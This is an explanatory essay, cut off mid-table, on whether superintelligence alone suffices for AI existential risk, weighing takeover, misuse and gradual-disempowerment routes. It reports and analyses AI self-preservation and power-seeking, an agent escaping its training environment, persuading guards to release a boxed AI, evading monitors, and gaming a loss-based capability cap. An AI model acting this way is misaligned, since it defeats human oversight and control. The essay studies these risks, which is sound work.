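# Which properties make advanced AI an existential risk, and whether superintelligence alone suffices

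## Existential risk and what it means for a property to suffice

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. People who take the possibility seriously disagree about where it comes from. Many point to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains that matter. Others put more weight on a system's goals, how poorly its makers understand it, the money and machines it can access, or the competition that pushes companies to deploy it early.

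Whether a superintelligent system would endanger humanity may depend on its goals, its access to the outside world and the people operating it. If it runs on a sealed computer, answers questions for careful people and has no goal beyond giving the next answer, it is hard to see how anyone would come to harm. Harm is much easier to picture if the system has a goal that conflicts with human interests, an internet connection, a budget and operators who cannot tell what it is planning. Some writers expect any laboratory that can build a superintelligent system to end up in the second situation more or less automatically. Others treat each of these conditions as separate, with its own odds.

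### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Discussions of existential risk usually start from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he called a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity stagnates forever below the level of technology it could have reached, reaches that level in a dismal state that nobody can repair, or reaches it in good condition but later ruins its prospects.

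In the debate about AI, existential catastrophe means either human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its own future. This definition is more human-centred than Bostrom's, which counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", so that flourishing successors could in principle carry its potential forward. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise held that replacement by another intelligent and sentient kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. On this view, people could lose power to machines without disaster. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, addressed this problem by making it a separate premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He also limited his concern to disempowerment that AI systems impose after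 people have lost control of them. The human-centred definition is easier to use when asking which properties make AI dangerous, because it does not require a prior theory of what makes a future good.

Existential risk should include more than extinction, although extinction alone would be a simpler test. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. That could be about as bad as extinction even if nobody died.

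The choice also changes how much an AI would have to do. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND research institute, described how his team tried to measure the difference. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this with nuclear war, disease and climate change. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could perhaps come close to killing everyone, but something would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

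The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed. The first requirement fits the scenarios the team examined, which are all deliberate campaigns, but it seems too strong as a general rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how, without any such objective, AI-run industry could outbid people for land and energy until they cannot feed themselves.

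AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing any real influence over where civilization goes. Extinction is irreversible by nature, but anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent must explain why people could never regain their influence, and a long period without recovery is not enough to show this.

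### Necessary, sufficient and aggravating conditions

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. Each is a necessary condition, because without it there is no fire. None is a sufficient condition, meaning one that guarantees the result, although the three together come close. Wind is an aggravating condition. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire, but it makes a fire spread faster.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out a more exact version for cases in which people call something "the cause". In the main example of Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove would have done as well. They also know that it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler overhead. Write A for the short circuit,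 X for the circumstances that had to accompany it, and Y for all the other complete ways of setting the house alight. The house catches fire if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

Mackie calls a factor in A's position an INUS condition, meaning "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

Superintelligence might be to existential catastrophe what the short circuit is to the fire. X would then include a harmful goal, access to the outside world and a failure of oversight. Y would include the routes to catastrophe that don't need superintelligence, such as people using a less capable system to make a pathogen. Calling superintelligence an INUS condition is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient, but anyone who thinks X is already in place would still have reason to worry.

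The question is whether an AI system's properties create a serious threat of catastrophe, which depends on how probable a catastrophe is given what people know. The properties can hardly guarantee one, and few people claim that they do. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. A harmless AI that nobody can inspect is risky in the same sense.

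### Sufficient on its own, or given a background

A property is *sufficient on its own* if it creates the threat whatever else is true, and *sufficient given a background* if it creates the threat only under further conditions, which should be stated. A spark is sufficient for a fire only given a background, because it starts one in a hay barn but not on the Moon.

Mackie calls the background a "causal field". The virus is a good answer to the question of what causes influenza in human beings, but not to the question of why some people fall ill in places where the virus is everywhere, because there it is present in the healthy and the sick alike. He thinks it is largely arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a condition, but we cannot treat it as both at once. He observes that hardly anything is sufficient without some field. Even the short circuit and the dry timber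 would not have burned the house if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the Earth a moment later. So "on its own" has to mean something like "in every situation in which people might realistically build the thing".

Many disagreements about superintelligence depend on which background conditions each side assumes. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, make a narrower claim than the title, which suggests that superintelligence is sufficient on its own. As quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), their thesis is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They therefore claim that superintelligence is sufficient under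 those background conditions.

Kraus's objections are nearly all about that background. He asks how hard it is to give a system the goals its makers intend, which is a question about methods. He asks whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, which depends on how well laboratories guard their systems, whether cheaper models monitor stronger ones, and whether billions of other AI agents would take its side. He also asks what will happen before such a system exists, since visible accidents might frighten governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep the other agents on humanity's side either, and that humanity responds badly to shocks. In effect, they predict that the background will not improve in time.

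Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. They treat access and autonomy as conditions to examine separately, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system of that ability to have them or get them. Both pairs could therefore accept the same formula and still seem to contradict each other.

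The dispute is partly about facts. People can disagree about whether the background conditions will hold, which depends on laboratories and governments. They can also disagree about whether a superintelligent system would supply any missing conditions itself. For example, a system that plans and persuades better than any human might convince someone to give it an internet connection.

### What each property belongs to

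It helps to ask what would have to change to remove each candidate property. Moving a system to a sealed computer removes its access but leaves its abilities unchanged. Inventing a better tool for reading its internal workings makes the system less opaque without changing anything inside it.

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) drew a distinction of this kind between the system, its operator and the context. They used the label "Property X" for intrinsically dangerous features such as agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and an understanding of power. They compared a system's capability to the total output of a country's power stations, and Property X to the carbon emitted. The climate suffers only when there is a lot of both. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as having little or no Property X, and Gato, a model trained to act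 in many different domains, as having a high degree of it. Their scheme groups together much of what lies outside the system, and the disputes above call for a finer division.

| Belongs to | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Capability | What it is able to do. Superintelligence is an extreme degree of it; strategic awareness, a grasp of what gaining or losing power over people would bring about, is one component. |
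| The system | Agency and goals | How far it observes, plans and acts to reach goals, and which outcomes it steers towards. A tendency to seek power belongs here. |
| People's knowledge of it | Opacity | Their inability to tell what it is computing, wants or will do. |
| People's methods | Alignment difficulty | How hard it is, with the methods at hand, to build a capable system that does not tend to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. |
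| Its situation | Access and resources | The actions open to it through tools, permissions, money, networks and machines. |
| The process that makes it | Self-improvement and speed | AI designing better AI, and the pace at which abilities grow. |
| The society around it | Market dynamics | The pressure that competition for profit, market share or strategic lead puts on those who build and use AI. |

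The factors in these rows affect one another. Matteucci and colleagues worry about a loop in which seeking power makes a system more capable, and being more capable gives it a fuller model of the world and so a better idea of how to seek power. Still, the factors call for different remedies, because a government can restrict access by law this year but cannot legislate away the difficulty of alignment.

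### Three routes to catastrophe

In a *takeover*, AI systems seize power that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. In *misuse*, people use AI to destroy or dominate, and the system may work exactly as they intend. In *gradual disempowerment*, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that most discussion has concerned misuse and abrupt takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord thought a true existential catastrophe was by nature a single decisive moment. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a contrasting "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold.

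A property can be necessary for one route and irrelevant to another. Takeover requires misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers, users or society intend. Misuse does not, because an obedient system would serve a would-be tyrant. A permanent tyranny counts as a loss of humanity's power even though a handful of people keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

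Sienicki and Sienicki show with a little probability theory why the slow route needs separate treatment. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe brought about by AI, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability of avoiding every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of avoiding the worst afterwards is 90 percent, the first term is 1 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance of slow disempowerment without a catastrophe, that would make up most of the risk, and an analysis of disasters alone would leave it out.

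### How the list of conditions grew

The earliest influential argument was about capability and how machines might gain it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Goals became central in 2008, when the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different aims would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

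Carlsmith then broke the case into six premises and gave each a probability. He listed planning, strategic awareness, commercial incentives and the difficulty of alignment separately, and relied less than some earlier writers on a sudden explosion of ability. In April 2021 he estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 through this kind of power-seeking at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

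At that time, capable AI agents were still mostly a prediction. In 2024, the *Science* article *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* reported that companies were shifting their attention to general systems that act and pursue goals autonomously. Such agents came into wide use in 2025 and 2026. They choose their own intermediate steps, use software tools and work through long tasks without a person approving each action. A laboratory that finished a superintelligent system today would very probably sell it as an agent, because many of its customers now want agents.

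## Whether superintelligence is sufficient or necessary

### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays, because a superintelligence must also surpass people at persuasion, strategy, scientific research and mathematics. The definition does not specify a system's goals or what it can access, so we can ask how much of the danger comes from intelligence and how much from these other properties.

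Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a simulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system, like an enormously improved scientific community. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thought that any of these could eventually build the other two.

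The definition does not quantify "greatly exceeds" or specify how many humans the system has to beat. A system could outthink any individual human and still lose to billions of people with armies, factories and their own AI systems.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a rival definition in 2007. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes it, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

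Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more.

This definition partly settles the question, because everything it ranks is already an agent pursuing reward. The review concludes that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. If so, a superintelligent agent needs only goals that conflict with ours to be a threat. But the definition scores an agent by a weighted sum of its performance across all possible environments, and humanity lives in only one. An agent with a very high score might have little power in ours, for example if it started out on a disconnected computer.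 Carlsmith leaves goals out of his definition. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at such things as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and he explicitly excludes "achieving objectives".

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, by contrast, replaces general intelligence with "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. This capacity depends on which other agents are present. Skill at negotiating, for example, is useless to an agent that is alone. The article defines a dangerous AI as one that combines high power-intelligence with relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others. The relationships it examines include competition, dependence and complementarity. Two agents that need the same land have a reason to fight, whereas agents with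 complementary skills may gain by keeping each other around.

Power-intelligence is probably closer to what people fear than general intelligence is. But it is less useful than Bostrom's definition for deciding whether superior thinking is dangerous, because it already includes much of an agent's position in the world.

### The case for sufficiency

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most forceful case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has roughly six steps:

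1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world and steer it. It gave humans their power over other species, and machines can have far more of it than humans do.
2. Engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. They understand the training process, which adjusts billions of numbers, but not the mind that results.
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because succeeding takes persistence.
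4. What it ends up wanting will not be what its makers intended.
5. Hardly anything it might want would be best served by a world full of flourishing people.
6. If it came to a conflict, the superintelligence would win.

The opening step relies on a comparison with other animals, which Carlsmith calls suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people control many aspects of how they build AI.

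Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about unintended wants with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only the selection pressure could hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems preferences that differ from the training target in equally strange ways.

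Those who argue that superintelligence is sufficient do not need to say how it would win. Yudkowsky has often explained why with chess, where a beginner who plays a far stronger program can be sure of losing without knowing which move will beat them. The comparison is fair as a point about prediction, but chess players start with equal forces, and here people would start with all the land and machinery.

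Only the first and last steps are about superintelligence itself. The second, third and fourth describe how companies make AI today, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their conclusion to systems built with something like current techniques. If engineers could specify a system's goals and check that they had succeeded, the fourth step would fail and the conclusion would not follow, even for an equally capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and think the problem is solvable in principle, but not by people working as they do now, who might get only one attempt.

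*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly claims that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals that are devastating by human standards and will be competent enough to achieve them. AI Impacts judges this argument "suggestive but not watertight". Superintelligence would explain only the competence, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect devastating goals.

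### Superintelligence without access, wants or bad goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has compared a superintelligent system on a computer with no output to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. In the comments on the forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, its author gave a similar example, writing that an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation would have zero strategic power.

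Strictly speaking, this refutes the claim that superintelligence is sufficient. But the refutation has little practical importance, since nobody would pay for a machine that produces nothing. Real locked-in patients can often still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. A useful superintelligence would need to be able to communicate at least that much.

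A more realistic candidate is a system that answers questions and has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would learn to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Because a forecast can influence events, as when an election prediction sways voters, the system would answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. The designers expect it to become safer with more computing power, because the training problem has a single best solution and the extra computation should bring the system closer to it.

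This is a research plan, so it cannot prove that a superintelligence of this kind would work. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that great understanding must come with desires.

People could still misuse a perfect question-answerer, for example by asking it how to make a pathogen. Keep the Future Human, an essay that calls for a halt before AI becomes highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once, accepts such passive "oracles" as useful technology. It contrasts a chainsaw, which can cause serious injury when used, with a pet tiger, which can attack on its own.

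The remaining case is a superintelligence with good goals. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom put forward in 2012, matters here. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People usually cite the thesis as a reason for alarm, because if it is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that killing people is wrong and so refrain.

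However, the orthogonality thesis holds that any goal can go with great intelligence, and that includes the goal of protecting people and leaving them in charge. The thesis therefore implies that superintelligence alone does not settle the outcome. It also doesn't establish how likely any goal is. A superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips, but concluding that it will probably have an equally bad goal requires a further claim about how training shapes goals.

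The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story", in which AI systems become extremely powerful and humanity survives because it has aligned them with human values. They doubt this story because they suspect that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and will seek power and self-preservation whatever their goals are. They also find the record of alignment techniques uninspiring. These may well be good reasons to expect bad goals or dangerous means, but they do not follow from high intelligence alone.

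Good goals may not be enough either. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a serious objection if existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human power, because even a superintelligence that ran everything for people's benefit would have disempowered them. A system that could take over but always leaves the decisions to people is harder to classify. People would still choose their own laws and leaders, but only because the system let them. Calling that a catastrophe seems strange, yet people would have no remedy if the system ever changed.

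### Whether the harmless cases would last

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that all these systems are possible but deny that they would stay harmless for long. A company that had spent billions on a sealed superintelligence would want to see some output, and whoever read it might be persuaded to give the system more access. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky ran small tests of this, playing an AI in a text chat while volunteers played its guard. He reported that he persuaded three out of five to let him out. He kept the transcripts secret, so we can learn little from the games except that some people who meant to refuse gave in to a human.

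The question-answerer looks unstable too. A short program could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and the combination would be an agent. The first owner might never do this, but other people would have similar systems before long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that somebody turns one into an agent without proper safeguards. The chance that it happens at least once in twenty years is

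1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

The reply to the case of the benevolent system is that few possible goals are good, and present methods are too crude to give a system one of those goals.

This strong reply makes the harmless cases much less reassuring, but it depends on facts about people that could change. Owners are impatient, software is easy to copy, and no law stops anyone from writing the short program. Bengio and colleagues want to use their Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If that worked, the 5 percent might be far lower. The 64 percent is also only the chance that an unsafe agent comes into existence. The agent would still have to prevail in a world where people had superintelligent question-answerers to help them. Superintelligence therefore seems sufficient if people are careless and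 competitive, but a good deal less dangerous otherwise.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument is incoherent because its two premises require different kinds of intelligence. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which people lose control of it, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

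Müller and Cannon think humans would lose control only to an AI with *general* intelligence, the broad sort that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are worth having. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A purely instrumental system could keep making paperclips forever, but we have less reason to think it could outmanoeuvre humanity. A generally intelligent system might outmanoeuvre us, but it could also reconsider its goal. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and if the meaning stays the same, Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false. They still expect that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

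The best answer is that the argument needs only one sense of intelligence. If intelligence means skill at predicting the world and finding means to ends, broad enough to cover science, strategy and persuasion, then loss of control doesn't seem to require anything more. Such a system could reason about ethics as well as any professor, if only because understanding people's moral views helps in dealing with them. It might still be indifferent to its own conclusions. It has to judge any new goal by some standard, and the standard it has is its current goal. For example, a paperclip maximizer considering whether to stop would decide against it, because stopping would lead to fewer paperclips.

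Müller and Cannon could respond that such a system has not understood the reasons against what it does. Some moral philosophers hold that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong and remain unmoved. That view might justify not calling the system "intelligent", but this would not protect people, because the system could still be better than they are at virology and at winning arguments. The charge of ambiguity therefore does not defeat a carefully stated risk argument, though it does count against anyone who treats the mere possibility of bad goals as evidence that they are likely.

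### Whether catastrophe requires superintelligence

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on superintelligence. His condition of "advanced capability" requires systems that outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. A system could meet it while being bad at other tasks, such as cooking or poetry. His premises also concern what AI systems do in aggregate, so no single system has to be strong enough to disempower humanity. He concedes that the broader worry about creating a more intelligent species may depend on machines that take over more of human thinking than his condition requires.

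Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that AI systems are only about as capable as skilled humans and asked what would happen if they all turned against people. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Together, those copies could do research, earn money, recruit human allies and establish themselves somewhere safe, even if none was more intelligent than a skilled human.

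To reproduce the estimate, suppose training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

The result depends heavily on the training figure. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. With that budget, the same calculation gives about 30,000 copies, which is closer to the staff of a large university than to the population of a country. The true number could be much higher, because companies keep buying computers after training ends and a copy may need far less than 10^14 operations a second. But human-level AI would not automatically lead to very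 large populations of AI workers.

The several hundred million tireless experts in Karnofsky's argument, who share their results, might well be a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definitions. If so, the argument shows only that no *individual* system has to be superintelligent. This narrower claim is still important, because a regulator who tested each model separately and found nothing above human level could miss the danger altogether.

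*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Like outstanding chief executives, officers and statesmen, such agents would be skilled at predicting how people and organisations will behave, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while adjusting them as things change. They could be weak at much else, because they could pay or persuade people to do what they can't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. The author expects no existential risk from AI agents before they reach human level at this kind of strategy, but expects it soon afterwards.

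A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop, with a little money and unsuitable goals, would hardly mean humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. This answers the objection by making resources part of the definition, but the resulting claim is close to a truism, since an agent better than every human organisation at achieving its goals will tend to achieve them. Another commenter pointed out that the threshold rises as people equip themselves with better AI. The author agreed but thought AI agents could adopt most of the same improvements.

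For judging the risk of an AI takeover, the strategic threshold still seems more useful than superintelligence. It does not help in judging the risk of misuse, because a group that wanted to release a pathogen could do the planning and persuasion itself and would need AI only for the biology.

### The uneven abilities of current systems

In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes disarray among mathematicians. The systems that produced the proof have not taken over anything, which rules out the view that any sufficiently spectacular intellectual ability is dangerous in itself. The proof also makes it harder to assume that excellence in one field brings excellence in every other, since settling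 a famous problem in number theory does not show that a system can run a company for ten years or win over a hostile government.

The fact that existing systems haven't taken over is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. These systems do not greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains, so they are not examples of what Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about. Evidence supports one theory over another only to the extent that the first made it more likely. People who think superintelligence would be fatal and people who think it would be harmless could both have expected systems at this level not to take over, so the absence of a takeover gives little reason to move from one view to the other.

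Current AI systems may lack the strategic skill, the inclination or the access to take over, and the fact that none has done so does not show which they lack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Such an escape is very far from a takeover, but it suggests that good containment is not the only reason a takeover has not happened.

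### Capability as the thing to limit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

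OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over N pieces

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says he thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, better prediction improves the intelligence that those techniques harness.

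Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's loss figures, and calls loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn by trial and reward to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants, and loss does not measure what they gain there. Faisal gives the numbers Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what a finished model can do.

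| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points. A limit based on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

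凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's other two objections. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit at almost no cost. A cap on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

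The figures seem to establish that loss alone would be a poor limit, but not that it is worthless. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Loss would have missed most of the progress in the earlier period and caught much more of it in the later one. He also warns that scores are hard to compare across companies, which use different data and divide up text differently.

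Another difficulty is that OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, and people are bad at next-token prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that even fairly small models of the time beat them at it. A model's loss does not show how it compares with people at science or strategy. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure could make that comparison properly. Nobody has a scale of ability on which each point represents the same increase, as each degree does on a thermometer.

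Kaplan proposes instead to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place independent auditors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models. His evasion test brings him closer to OpenAI than the disagreement over loss suggests, because Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could satisfy such a limit by holding back a more capable model or by building a better monitor.

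## Agency and goal-directed action

An intelligent system can predict what would happen if somebody took a certain action. An agent also takes the action, checks the result and tries something else if it failed. Many researchers think this difference matters more than how intelligent the system is. A cap on capability ignores the difference, because it treats a system that only explains protein chemistry the same way as one that runs laboratories by itself.

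Karnofsky described the difference between a *tool* and an *agent* with two short programs, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both programs calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would be a tool by default, because nearly all existing software was. If agency is a separate step, as in these programs, people could build a superintelligence without it.

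### Four accounts of agency

Bengio and colleagues define agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They give agency three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, or its access to the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is its drive to pursue goals and its capacity to hold preferences about its environment.
- *Intelligence* is its ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and use it.

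A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only how probable each label is has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers give one label twice the weight of another. Because a system could equally well have had the opposite preference, it needs a lasting memory of which one it has.

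Carlsmith uses two conditions, *agentic planning* and *strategic awareness*. A system meets the first if it uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve some objective, and then carries them out. It meets the second if that model is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith does not require a planner to have any particular access, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. The system also doesn't have to deliberate as people do, provided that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans.

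The AI researcher Richard Ngo grades systems on six separate traits:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or judging plans by their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to distant and long-term effects
- coherence, or working as a whole towards one plan
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

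A system may score high on some of these and low on others. Ngo also distinguishes the objective for which engineers select a system from any goal the system itself has. Evolution gave ants the instincts to maintain an elaborate society, but presumably no ant has the goal of maintaining one.

Matteucci and colleagues call a cluster of such traits "Property X". They admit that nobody can yet define or measure it precisely, but they expect experts to agree when rating particular systems. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT low to medium and CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, medium. They rated Gato high because it showed planning and strategic awareness within each of many domains. They use "strategic awareness" more loosely than Carlsmith does, since a system can play a video game well without understanding anything about power over people.

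Applying each account to four systems shows how the accounts differ. Some of these verdicts are the researchers' own, and the rest are inferences from their definitions.

| System | Bengio and colleagues | Carlsmith | Ngo | Matteucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
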